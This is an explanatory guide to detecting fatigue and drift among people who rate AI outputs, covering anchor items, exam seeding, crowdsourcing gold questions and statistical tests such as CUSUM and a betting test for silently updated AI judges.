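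The students may also have been talking to each other. Three people working separately at their own speeds would rarely reach the same tweet within the same minute, yet this happened 901 times. The software didn't show them each other's labels, but they could have been sitting in the same room. Nothing in the paper shows that they compared answers. Still, their energy and interpretation should hardly differ between labels 30 seconds apart and labels 30 minutes apart, so talking seems a better explanation for the drop in agreement from 0.98 to 0.80. If that is the reason, live sessions would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

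Kappa also can't show which student changed. One may have drifted away from the other two, or all three may have moved in different directions. The project had no anchor items, so nobody can tell which happened. The paper now recommends relabeling a small fixed set of training tweets at the start of every batch, which would have helped tell these cases apart.

### Sudden lapses within a session

An average can also hide people whose work gets much worse partway through. The images in CIFAR-10H have known correct labels, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* compared each person's accuracy on their first 100 images with their last 100. Only 18 of the 2,571 workers (fewer than 1%) lost more than 10 percentage points. The paper doesn't report how many improved by that much.

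People lost accuracy in different ways. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% for a short stretch around the middle of the session, then recovered fully. A fixed break after every hour wouldn't necessarily have prevented either lapse.

Half of the 18 workers also passed the session's attention checks, which are easy questions meant to catch people who aren't paying attention. The person with the brief lapse got nine of ten right. With only ten checks among 200 images, a lapse of 20 images may include only one check. A team that wants to catch short lapses also needs to look at behavior between the checks.

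### Time of day at Bing

The largest body of evidence from people who rate software comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analyzed several hundred thousand scores that trained judges gave to web pages. Scores rose by 1.09 points on a 100-point scale for each hour of a session. As the session went on, scores also varied less from page to page, and judges spent less time on each page. The researchers think tired judges find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it thoroughly.

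Time of day had a larger effect. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, depending on the hour, and were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for which judges were working. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a team that scored the old version before dawn and the new one after lunch could mistake a time-of-day effect for an improvement. An AI company that hires raters in several time zones can easily make this mistake.

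In April 2021, one of Bing's daily quality measures changed by about 1.5 points almost overnight, compared with a normal change of 0.1. Much of the change came from judges in a few countries where a religious festival had just begun. When Microsoft collected new labels, the measure returned to normal. The cause is still uncertain, but collecting new labels was an easy way to avoid a wrong conclusion.

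Thomas and colleagues also found that judges' accuracy on items with known answers was 0.3% lower for each additional kind of task they took on in a day. They do not claim that switching tasks caused the errors, since judges may switch because they are already doing badly. Even if it did, rotating a rater among three kinds of task would reduce accuracy very little.

Familiarity also raised scores, by about half a point each time a judge saw another page from the same website. Raters might similarly grow to like the style of one AI system, which would be another reason to mix systems within a session.

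### Choosing session lengths

Bing's judges, the mammogram readers, the airport screeners and the food inspectors all became less likely to find fault as they worked. Finding fault takes more effort, because someone usually has to document it or follow it up. Other raters, such as the radiologists in the morning workshop, became more likely to find fault, so a team shouldn't assume which way its raters will drift. But the team can make passing and failing an output take equal effort, for example by requiring a written sentence for both. If only a fail requires a sentence, a tired rater has a reason to pass the output.

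No trial has compared session lengths for people who rate AI outputs. These settings are reasonable starting points, based on the studies of other work:

| Type of work | Longest stretch without a break | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers at the rater's own pace | 2 hours | 10 minutes or more, with extra breaks whenever the rater wants |
| Fast queues of more than about five items a minute | 20 to 30 minutes | 10 minutes, or a different task |
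| Long agent records | 2 hours | Between records rather than in the middle of one |

Six hours of scoring a day is a sensible maximum, since the best schedule for the English exam used that total. For fast queues, slowing the pace may help more than adding breaks.

The evidence on breaks is more limited. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* reports that pauses of 5 to 10 minutes with food, light exercise or mindfulness improved speed and accuracy in field studies of workers such as flight crews and data-entry staff. In an hour-long baggage test that Buser and colleagues cite, novices did equally well with 5-minute breaks, 10-minute breaks or breaks they chose themselves. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds much of the research on break timing contradictory, possibly because the jobs differ so much.

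Raters should have a say in when they rest, but not complete control. Hata and colleagues cite research showing that people misjudge how long they need to recover. A maximum session length protects those who would otherwise keep going.

The schedule should also treat every system alike. Shuffling the outputs within each session helps keep tiredness and time of day from favoring one system. A team comparing this month's ratings with last month's should schedule sessions at similar hours and on similar days of the week. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing work on all systems at the same time and having judges score some items in more than one batch.

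### Warning signs to log

The team can check for most of the useful signs of fatigue by recording only who gave each score, when, and how long it took. From these records, the team can work out how many outputs the rater had scored since the last break and compare early work with late work.

- **Share of outputs flagged.** If outputs come in random order, a rater who flags 12% in the first half hour and 6% in the second hour has probably changed.
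- **Spread of scores.** Scores that bunch together late in a session, as they did at Bing, may mean that the rater has stopped making distinctions.
- **Time per output.** This should take length into account. A score for a 3,000-word record after 20 seconds is a clear warning, but a gradual speed-up may only be practice.
- **Repeated wording.** Comments that would fit almost any output are a sign of reduced effort even when the scores look normal.
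- **Runs of identical labels.** These need a baseline, because long runs are normal when one label is common.

If labels come in random order, the expected average run is approximately:

1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

Here pᵢ is the share of outputs that receive label i, and Σ means adding the squares of the shares. A rater who passes half of the outputs and fails the rest should have an average run of 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 2. A rater who passes 90% should average 1 / (1 − 0.82), or about 5.6. The Setswana paper recommends an alert when the average run exceeds 1.8. Its final labels were 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give an average run of about 1.6 by chance. The same alert would go off constantly for a rater who honestly passes most outputs, so each rater's average run should be compared with the one expected from their own mix of labels.

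None of these signs proves that a rater is tired. The mammogram readers sped up by a quarter and flagged far fewer cases without a clear loss of accuracy. But a warning sign can help the team decide where to look, and anchor items from early and late in the session can then help separate fatigue from a shift in the rater's threshold. One session won't contain enough anchor items for this. Buser found that airports need about 100 test images per screener for a reasonably reliable hit rate, so a team will have to combine many sessions or many raters.

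Raters should know what the team records and why. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* warns that employers could use records of people's accuracy over time to monitor individual workers. If raters lose pay for an hour of fast work, they will learn to wait before they click, and the team will no longer be able to use response times to judge how carefully they read.

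## Choosing anchor items and fixing their scores

Anchor items can reveal drift only if their reference scores are sound and raters can't tell them apart from ordinary work. Exam boards, crowdsourcing companies and airports have built sets of hidden test items and run into different problems.

### Exam seeds, gold questions and fictional weapons

In England, examiners do most of their marking on screen. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose real student answers to use as "seeds" and agree on a mark for each. Each seed also has a tolerance, according to *Exam marking* (2018) by Ofqual, the exam regulator. A one-mark question usually has none. If the agreed mark on an eight-mark question is 6, the board might accept 5, 6 or 7, because competent examiners can reasonably differ.

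An examiner who goes outside the tolerance has to stop marking that question while a team leader reviews their work, but can continue marking other questions. Examiners who fail repeatedly may be permanently barred from marking the question. The board may also check and correct the marks these examiners have already given, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Some boards also use seeds to test examiners before they start marking. According to WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, examiners mark eight seeds per question and have to stop if they get too many wrong. American exam programs call their seeds "validity responses", and Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency* recommends rescoring the answers marked by raters who do badly on them.

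Companies that hire large numbers of people online for small tasks use *gold questions*, which have known answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on one platform, Figure Eight. A new worker takes a quiz of ten gold questions, then gets pages of ten tasks, each page including one gold question. The platform no longer treats workers as trusted if their accuracy on gold questions falls below 70%.

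Airports call their use of fictional weapons *threat image projection*. The software can add a weapon to the image of a real bag or show a complete image of a bag that isn't there. Manufacturers were already preparing such systems for US airports when Route Fifty published *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that at many airports under European rules, screeners who miss too many weapons must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Real weapons are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report anything, and the fictional ones also counteract this.

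Screeners find out immediately whether they caught a fictional weapon. This is good training, but it also reveals which images were tests. An AI team that wants to reuse an anchor item shouldn't give raters immediate feedback on it. The team can tell raters about the general pattern of their errors and retire any items it discusses with them.

### Fixing a reference score

A team can build its first set in five steps:

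1. Collect candidates from real outputs. Take some at random and others because they contain a flaw the team cares about.
2. Have at least three experts score each candidate alone, without seeing each other's scores or any machine's score.
3. Bring the experts together to discuss the items on which they differed.
4. Drop any item they still dispute.
5. Record the final score, the tolerance, the reason for the score, the experts' original scores and names, and the date.

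If real outputs contain too few examples of a rare failure, the team may have to plant one, for instance by changing a dosage in a sound medical summary. Planted flaws can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport to which software had added fictional weapons. They judged that 34% contained a visible glitch or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. A changed dosage would look similarly unrealistic if it contradicted the next sentence. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is should read the item before it goes into the set.

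Experts should score before they see any machine score, because of anchoring bias. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. A team that used scores influenced in this way to check its automated judge would count the judge's mistakes as correct.

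The same article describes other difficulties of working alone. Experts find it hard to sum up a long answer in a single number when the rubric is complex, and they refine their criteria as they go, partly in response to the outputs they happen to see. Scoring each criterion separately helps with the first problem. For the second, experts can rescore their first 20 items at the end without looking at the earlier scores. If the two sets of scores differ much, the experts hadn't settled on a standard when they began.

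Discussion can also produce false agreement when everyone defers to the most senior person, so the scores the experts gave beforehand are worth keeping. A reference score of 4 is more secure if the three experts started at 4, 4 and 4 than if they started at 2, 4 and 5.

*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that one or more senior examiners usually set a seed's mark, and that the four exam boards studied kept no formal record of who was involved. Without that record, nobody can check whether the reference scores lean toward one person's taste. Practice answers can be better documented. *Online standardisation*, an Ofqual report on how examiners learn to apply a mark scheme, says they can come with the agreed mark, the reason for it, and notes showing where the student earned each mark. A team needs the same information about its anchor items when a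 rater challenges one.

Disputed items should be dropped, but difficult ones can stay if the experts agree on the score. Rhead and colleagues warn that a seed many examiners get wrong may be a good seed, because it exposes problems in their marking. For example, if all three experts see that a confident answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, and half the raters miss it, the item has revealed a problem in the rating.

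### What the set should contain

Seeds that everyone marks correctly may be of little use. In 2015, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark in about 95% of some 2.2 million checks on physics seeds, most of which were short, objective questions. Rhead and colleagues point out that a seed worth many marks might get perfect agreement because the student left the answer blank.

An anchor set needs some items close to the line between pass and fail, because these are the most sensitive to a small shift in a rater's standard. Suppose a rater scores answers out of 100 in their head and passes anything above 60, but by spring passes anything above 50. An item that deserves 55 would go from fail to pass. If every anchor item deserves either 20 or 90, the rater's verdicts won't change, and the rater will look steady despite the drift. The set also needs some easy items, because a rater who passes an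 obviously terrible answer has probably stopped reading, while even careful raters sometimes miss a close call.

A set made up entirely of failures has a different problem. Here is a rater who has become quicker to flag things:

| | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| April | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

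If the team only had flawed items, it would see the hit rate rise from 84% to 93% and conclude that the rater had improved. Results on the sound items show that the rater is no better at telling good outputs from bad ones and now flags nearly a third of the good ones. With only sound items, the team would conclude, just as wrongly, that the rater had gotten worse.

On a graded scale, the anchor items should cover every score. If they all deserve a 3 out of 5, they won't reveal a rater who never gives a 1 or a 5.

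The set also needs examples of every important type of failure, and the team should check the hit rate for each type separately. Suppose raters check a coding agent's work, and the set has ten items each for invented functions, deleted files, skipped tests and exposed passwords. One rater flags nine of each of the first three types but only one of the exposed passwords. The overall hit rate of 70% might suggest a mediocre rater, but the separate rates show that the rater is good at catching everything except exposed passwords. If the set had no password items, the hit rate would be 90% and the team would miss the problem.

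A reasonable mix of anchors is half sound and half flawed. Checco and colleagues list an even spread across the possible answers as one property of a good gold set, because a lopsided set can prime workers to expect a particular answer. The mix can also affect how raters judge the other items. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study of annoying sentences in research papers, kept some older, rarely annoying sentences in its second batch because the share of a category can change how readily people apply it.

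This risk is small when anchor items are a small part of the work. Suppose 10% of ordinary outputs are flawed and one output in 20 is an anchor item, which is about the usual rate for exam seeds. If half the anchor items are flawed, the share of flawed outputs that a rater sees rises from 10% to 12%.

### How raters recognize anchor items

Raters remember striking outputs. Someone who has read a chatbot's sonnet about tax evasion will recognize it six months later and may remember the score they gave it. Anchor items that a team wants to reuse should therefore be forgettable, and each rater should see a striking item only once.

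Evaluators may also recognize an anchor item by clues unrelated to its content, such as an odd identification number, slower loading, or always being last on the page. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires airports to vary where the fictional weapon appears and forbids any sign that one is coming. An AI answer from last year's model may stand out because the current model writes differently, so a panel that scores only the newest system needs anchor items from recent versions.

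*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) shows how much a badly disguised set can distort results. In this study, crowd workers compared compressed videos with the originals. The researchers invited back 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier tests, found a systematic pattern in their answers, and concluded that a gold question's file metadata should never correspond to the expected answer. (File size is an obvious example, since a heavily compressed video is smaller.)

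With the original gold questions, workers rated lightly compressed video almost two points worse than the source, although in theory the difference shouldn't have been visible. With redesigned questions, which rejected 38.8% of submissions, the gap shrank to 0.09 points, within the margin of error. Each session also included a second group of gold questions that the researchers didn't use to reject anyone. The remaining workers passed these 97.5% of the time. An AI team can do the same by using one group of anchor items for feedback and retraining, and never discussing the other with raters. If scores rise only on the first group, the raters have learned those items rather than the standard.

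### How crowd workers could pool what they see

Raters can also find gold questions by comparing notes, even when those questions look like all the others. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that makes a digital fingerprint of each task a worker sees and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often each task has appeared. Gold questions come from a small pool, so they appear more often than other tasks.

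For example, a job might have 2,000 ordinary tasks, each given to three workers, and 100 gold questions. Under Figure Eight's default settings, a worker who does the quiz and one page of tasks sees 11 gold questions. After 50 such workers, the average gold question has appeared 5.5 times, while no ordinary task can appear more than three times. The plug-in can therefore identify gold questions by how often they appear, without understanding them. It can also match near-copies, so changing a few words in each gold question wouldn't necessarily hide it.

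Checco and colleagues tested the scheme on records from real crowdsourcing jobs. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in, answered the suspected gold questions normally and guessed on the rest. In the larger job, workers could skip about half of the questions and still stay above the 70% accuracy they needed. When only a tenth of workers took part, they saved hardly any time.

This was a simulation, and the researchers didn't find anyone using such a tool. But crowd workers do share information about jobs on forums, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that small pools of gold questions are a problem when the questions repeat and workers flag them.

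Workers may be more honest than the simulation assumed. In an experiment with 244 people, Checco and colleagues gave some of them a version of the plug-in that correctly marked every gold question. These workers spent longer on the marked questions, but their accuracy on the others didn't fall. They knew that the people running the job had supplied the plug-in, which may have made them behave better than usual. Even if their behavior was typical, the gold questions would have become less useful, because results on questions that get extra time are a poor guide to the rest of the work.

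Raters on a panel of five can identify anchor items without any software. If each ordinary output goes to one person and each anchor item goes to all five, a conversation over lunch about a strange answer is enough to reveal that everyone received it. A linking set also helps hide the anchors because it sends some ordinary outputs to everyone, so an output that everyone has seen isn't necessarily a test.

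### How large a pool to keep

The most direct protection is a larger pool, but it's expensive. In one of Checco and colleagues' examples, raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. They also tried always showing the gold question that workers had seen least often, but this made no significant difference. Keeping the same workers for longer helps because fewer people take the opening quiz.

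Under European rules, an airport that shows screeners complete images of fictional bags must have a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months. Suppose a rater scores 200 AI outputs a week, ten of which are anchor items. Meeting the airport standard would take 520 anchor items, but if the team lets an item return after three months, it needs only 130. A small team will probably have to accept the shorter gap, at least for short and unremarkable answers.

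A team can also enlarge the pool by making several items from one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes earlier work on "programmatic gold", which generates new questions by altering data that people have already labeled, with manual checks to decide which alterations to use. For example, a team could take a sound summary and make one version with a wrong date, another with a missing warning and a third with an invented quotation. No rater should see more than one version, because the differences will reveal the flaw.

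### Retiring items and tying new ones to old

Exam boards routinely retire seeds. *Quality of marking*, a guide to the data that boards send to Ofqual, tells them to leave retired seeds out of that data. An AI team should retire an item when a rater mentions it, when raters suddenly start getting it right much faster, or when the facts behind it change. For example, an answer that correctly names a country's prime minister can become wrong after an election. A deliberate change to the rubric may also make a reference score out of date.

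Someone who doesn't score outputs should manage the anchor set. In the UK, the company QinetiQ creates and manages the items that airports use to build their libraries of fictional weapons. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company also reviews the finished images for quality and consistency on behalf of the authorities.

New anchor items can introduce errors because the experts who score them also drift. Suppose a team replaces some of its anchor items after its experts have become 0.3 points stricter. The new reference scores will be 0.3 points too low, so a rater whose standard hasn't changed will look 0.3 points too lenient on the new items.

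The team can catch this by mixing some old anchor items, with their scores hidden, into the experts' batch. If the old items have an average reference score of 3.5 and the experts now give them 3.2, their scoring standard has shifted. They should reread the recorded reasons for the old scores and then score the whole batch again. The team should choose old items the experts are unlikely to remember, or have a different group of experts do the check.

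It's also safer to replace about a quarter of the set at a time. The team can then compare raters' January and April results on only the items that were in the set both times, so a harder or easier batch of new items won't look like a change in the raters. Before it retires the old items, the team can run them alongside the new ones for a month to check that raters are about equally far from the reference scores on both.

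### When there is no correct score

Many judgments about AI outputs are matters of opinion. If two reasonable people disagree about whether an answer is condescending, an expert's score is to some extent just a third opinion. A tolerance of one point doesn't fully solve this problem, but a team can still monitor raters on subjective tasks.

One option is to keep all the experts' scores. Suppose ten experts rate the warmth of a reply, and two give it a 3, five give it a 4 and three give it a 5, for an average of 4.1. A 3 from a rater is reasonable, since two experts gave the same score. But a rater who averages 0.6 points below the experts across 50 such items is more severe than they are. If the gap was 0.1 in January, the rater has probably drifted. Ten experts per item cost a lot, though, and the average depends on who they are. Ten nurses and ten software engineers might have quite different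 ideas of what makes a reply warm.

A cheaper option is to use only items on which the experts agree, even if the task as a whole is subjective. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* does this for people who choose the better of two AI responses, by selecting questions whose answers are highly certain. Such items are good for catching people who have stopped paying attention, but less good at detecting a change in taste, which would appear first in the close comparisons this method leaves out.

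The last option needs no experts. The team gives raters some items they have already scored, without telling them, and checks whether the scores match. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* did this with 40 early sentences from each of two batches. The researchers gave each sentence a new identifier and mixed it into the annotator's later work. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated sentences and the other to 67.

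The same two people agreed very little with each other. Of the 138 sentences that annoyed at least one of them, only 19 annoyed both, and their kappa was 0.18. The repeats suggest that this low agreement came mostly from two different but fairly stable standards, not from noise in the labels. The label changes on the repeats also had no clear direction. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to it and none away.

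Still, 61 matches out of 80 is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Both annotators called roughly four-fifths of the recent sentences legitimate, so around 65% of repeated labels would match by chance. Some raters may also remember their first labels, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

Repeated items can't show whether a rater is right. A rater who doesn't notice fake citations will miss the same one twice and be scored as perfectly consistent.

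Repeated items also can't reveal changes that happen outside the interval between their two showings. Each repeat in this study came from the same batch as the original, so the repeats couldn't detect the rise in the second annotator's rate from one batch to the next. The first annotator's rate seems to have risen in a similar way, from 11.5% of recent sentences found annoying in the main study to 17.9% in a later set. The repeats within that later set didn't reveal the change, since 80% kept their labels. To detect slow drift, a team has to bring items back after weeks or months, and keep bringing back some from the first session.

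## Seeding anchor items and testing for drift

Even a careful rater sometimes misses the reference score by a point, so a handful of anchor items can't show whether the rater's standard has moved. The team has to decide how many anchors to mix in and how large a gap from the reference scores counts as drift, based on how small a shift it wants to catch and how soon.

### The average difference

The basic measure is the average of the rater's score minus the reference score:

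d̄ = (1/n) · Σ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the rater's score on anchor item i, rᵢ is the reference score, and n is the number of anchor items. A positive average means the rater is lenient. The standard error, which is how far this average typically strays through luck alone, is:

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose a rater scores 25 anchor items and averages 0.2 points above the reference scores, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.16, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. The rater may be half a point too lenient or not lenient at all.

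A rater who has always scored anchor items an average of 0.2 points too high is lenient but hasn't drifted. To find drift, the team measures each rater's usual error over the first few weeks and subtracts it from later errors.

Some programs instead average the absolute differences, ignoring the plus and minus signs. This measures the size of a rater's errors but not whether the rater scores too high or too low overall. Suppose two raters each score 40 anchor items. The first is a point too high on ten and a point too low on another ten, and the second is a point too high on 20. Both have an average absolute difference of 0.5, but the signed average is 0 for the first rater and 0.5 for the second. The first is inconsistent and the second is lenient, and only the second would make a system look better than it is.

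A medical example shows how much the direction of grade changes can matter. In *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification*, five raters graded the same heat scans twice. They gave the same grade both times in 83.3% of 390 pairs, which looks steady. But of the 65 grades that changed, 49 went down and only 16 went up. One rater made 21 of the 49 downward changes.

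### How many anchor items a test needs

The number of anchor items needed to detect a shift of size Δ is:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) · s / Δ]²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so a rater who hasn't changed will fail the test one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test catches a real shift of that size four times in five. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and a shift of 0.3, the test needs about 56 anchor ratings.

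A rater who scores 100 items a day, 5% of them anchors, scores five anchors a day and takes 12 working days to reach 56. Ten such raters score 50 anchors a day, so if they all drifted in the same direction, the shift would show in two days.

| Shift to detect | Anchor items needed | Days for one rater | Days for ten raters who drift together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 12 | 2 |
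| 0.2 | 126 | 26 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 503 | 101 | 11 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many anchor ratings. A shift of 0.1 is practically undetectable for a single rater, because finding it would take five months and the rater might have changed again by then.

The standard deviation of 0.8 is an assumption, but exam data suggest it's about right for a five-point scale. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analyzed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters in an American exam program gave to hidden anchor items. On a scale from 0 to 2, the absolute differences between these scores and the anchors' known scores averaged 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.38, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 for the signed differences. A scale from 1 to 5 is twice as wide, so a similar rater would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 on it.

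The team may need more than 56 anchor items, because the formula assumes that it already knows the rater's usual difference precisely. If the team compares April with January, using the same number of anchor items from each month, chance affects both averages, so it needs 112 from each.

The other problem arises when a team pools its raters' scores. In the exam data, 22% of the variation in accuracy came from the answers, because some were hard for everyone to score. If ten raters all score the same five anchor items each day, one hard item affects all ten raters' scores. Taking 22% as a rough guide, the panel would need about three times as many scores, and detecting a 0.3-point shift would take four days instead of two. Giving each rater different anchor items largely avoids the problem. So does comparing the panel's scores with its own earlier scores on the same items, as long as the raters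 don't remember them.

Pooling can also hide drift. If five raters become 0.3 points stricter and five become 0.3 points more lenient, the panel's average doesn't change. The team should therefore test the panel often and also test each rater separately, but less often.

### Setting the seeding rate

Making 5% of items anchors is a sensible starting point. The exam program in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* used that rate and also had a second person score 15% of the answers. Doubling the rate to 10% would cut the wait to test one rater for drift from 12 days to six, but each extra anchor replaces an ordinary output the rater could have scored.

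A higher rate also uses up the pool faster. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of AI-written image captions, used a crowdsourcing platform that never showed a worker the same known-answer question twice, so the size of the pool limited how much each person could do. With 130 anchor items and a rate of 5%, a rater can score 2,600 items before the pool runs out. At 100 items a day, the pool lasts 26 working days, or 13 if the rate is 10%.

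It makes sense to raise the seeding rate during a new rater's first weeks, after a long absence, after a change to the rubric, and just before the team decides whether to release a new version. At 20%, a rater reaches 56 anchor items in three days.

Experience is a poor reason to give a rater fewer anchor items. In the exam program, raters who had worked on nine or more projects were no more accurate than beginners, and education made no difference. Results on the qualifying test predicted later accuracy only slightly. Raters who had once been off by two points during that test were later about 0.02 points less accurate than others with similar results.

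A well-known rule suggests a different rate. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many control questions, their name for anchor items, give the most accurate final answers when each worker can answer only a fixed number of questions. In their simplest model, every worker has a constant bias, and the expected squared error in the final answers is proportional to:

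(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Here ℓ is the number of questions a worker answers and k is how many of those are control questions. More control questions give a better estimate of the worker's bias, which shrinks the numerator, but they leave fewer answers to the real questions, which shrinks the denominator. The best compromise is roughly k = √ℓ. A worker who answers 100 questions should get about ten control questions (10%), and one who answers 2,000 should get about 45 (just over 2%).

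If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best number of control questions rises to about √(3ℓ), or 17 in 100. It falls if the analyst estimates the workers' biases and the correct answers together, because the real questions then also provide information about the workers. But this depends on having the right model. When Liu and colleagues used a model that assumed no bias to analyze simulated workers who were biased, the joint method needed almost half of all questions to be controls and was still less accurate than the simpler method.

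In their real data, 155 students estimated the prices of household items, and all of them tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with each other would not have revealed this shared bias.

The square-root rule is for correcting answers at the end of a project, and it assumes each worker's bias is constant. A team looking for drift has to measure that bias repeatedly. For a rater who scores 2,000 items a month, the rule gives 45 anchor items, which is too few to detect a 0.3-point shift within the month. A rate of 5% gives 100.

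### Checking too often

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so updating the test automatically every time a rater scores an anchor item makes a false alarm more likely. A team that tests a steady rater once a month, using only that month's items, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests every week, the chance is 93%.

Testing a running average after every item has the same problem, even though successive tests share most of their data. The average fluctuates by chance, so a team that checks it constantly will eventually see an extreme value even if the evaluator has not drifted.

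The simplest solution is to choose the number of items in advance, say 56, and test for drift once when the rater reaches it. But a rater whose standard shifts badly on the first day can then go on scoring for more than two weeks before anyone checks.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have a similar problem detecting when a machine has slipped out of adjustment, and they often use a *control chart*. The team plots an average at regular intervals and raises an alarm if a point falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors above or below the normal value.

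With 25 anchor items a week and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.16 and the limits are ±0.48. A steady rater would cross them by chance about once in 370 weeks. If the rater suddenly became 0.8 points more lenient, the chart would almost certainly show it in the first week. But a shift of 0.3 has about a 13% chance of crossing the limit in any one week, so the team would take about eight weeks on average to detect it. The team judges each week's result alone, so several slightly high weeks in a row don't count as evidence.

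A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds them up. For a rater who may be getting more lenient, the rule is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + d̄ₜ − 0.15)

Here d̄ₜ is the average difference in week t, after subtracting the rater's usual difference. The 0.15 is half of the shift the team wants to catch. Small positive differences therefore don't accumulate, and the sum never goes below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later problem. The team raises an alarm when the sum passes 0.5. In this made-up example, the rater becomes about 0.3 points more lenient after week 5:

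| Week | Average difference | Minus 0.15 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.70 (alarm) |

No single week crosses the control chart's limit of 0.48, so that chart would not have raised an alarm. The CUSUM raises one in week 10. The sum was last at zero in week 5, which suggests that the change began soon after. A second sum, with the sign of d̄ₜ reversed, detects raters who are getting stricter.

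With these settings, the CUSUM takes about four weeks on average to detect a 0.3-point shift, half as long as the control chart. It would raise a false alarm for one steady rater about once in 17 years, or about once in 20 months across a panel of ten. These figures assume the weekly averages vary only by chance. A rater who has good and bad weeks will set off the CUSUM more often.

### A bet against the judge

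Another kind of test stays valid however often someone checks the results. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops one for automated judges. A company may use an AI judge to score its product's answers every day, and the judge's provider may update the judge without notice. If scores then fall, the company can't tell whether its product got worse or the judge got stricter.

Li had a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score simulated streams of 1,200 items. After every fifth item, it also re-scored one of 200 anchor items with fixed human scores. One set of streams contained answers from AI assistants, and another contained summaries. Li first tried what the paper calls the industry's default, which is to run a z-test after each new anchor item, comparing the judge's recent anchor scores with its usual ones. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the assistant streams and 67% of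 the summary streams.

This z-test was set at 5% for each look, so a stricter limit would have produced fewer false alarms, though more slowly. Li's alternative controls the error over the whole stream. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each anchor item, bets that the judge will be more lenient than usual. After the item, the gambler's money changes as follows:

new total = old total × [1 + λ(g − q)]

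- g is the judge's score minus the human score on this item, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means the two scores match.
- q is the average of g over all the anchor items when monitoring began.
- λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses using only earlier results.

Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is 1. If the judge scores an item 0.2 above the human score (on a scale from 0 to 1), g is 0.6 and the gambler gains 10%. If the judge scores it 0.2 below, the gambler loses 10%.

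As long as the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, so no betting strategy can make money on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is then at most 1%, however long the gambler plays and however often someone checks the total. For the assistant answers, Li ran ten of these bets at once, one in each direction for each of five criteria, and raised an alarm if any reached $100. The chance of a false alarm over the whole stream is therefore at most 10%, and the actual rate was 3%.

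Li then replaced the judge with a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to imitate a silent update. The new judge was slightly more lenient overall, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.3 on a five-point scale. The betting test detected the change in all 60 assistant streams and 50 of the 60 summary streams, typically after about 100 anchor items for the assistant answers and slightly more for the summaries.

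The betting test needed that many because the shift was small and the judge's scores on single items varied a lot. A team can't make up for too few anchor items with a better test. When Li used only 50 anchor items and re-scored one after every 20 ordinary items, the test had about 45 anchor scores after the change. It detected the same update in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset, which is close to the usual exam rate of 5%.

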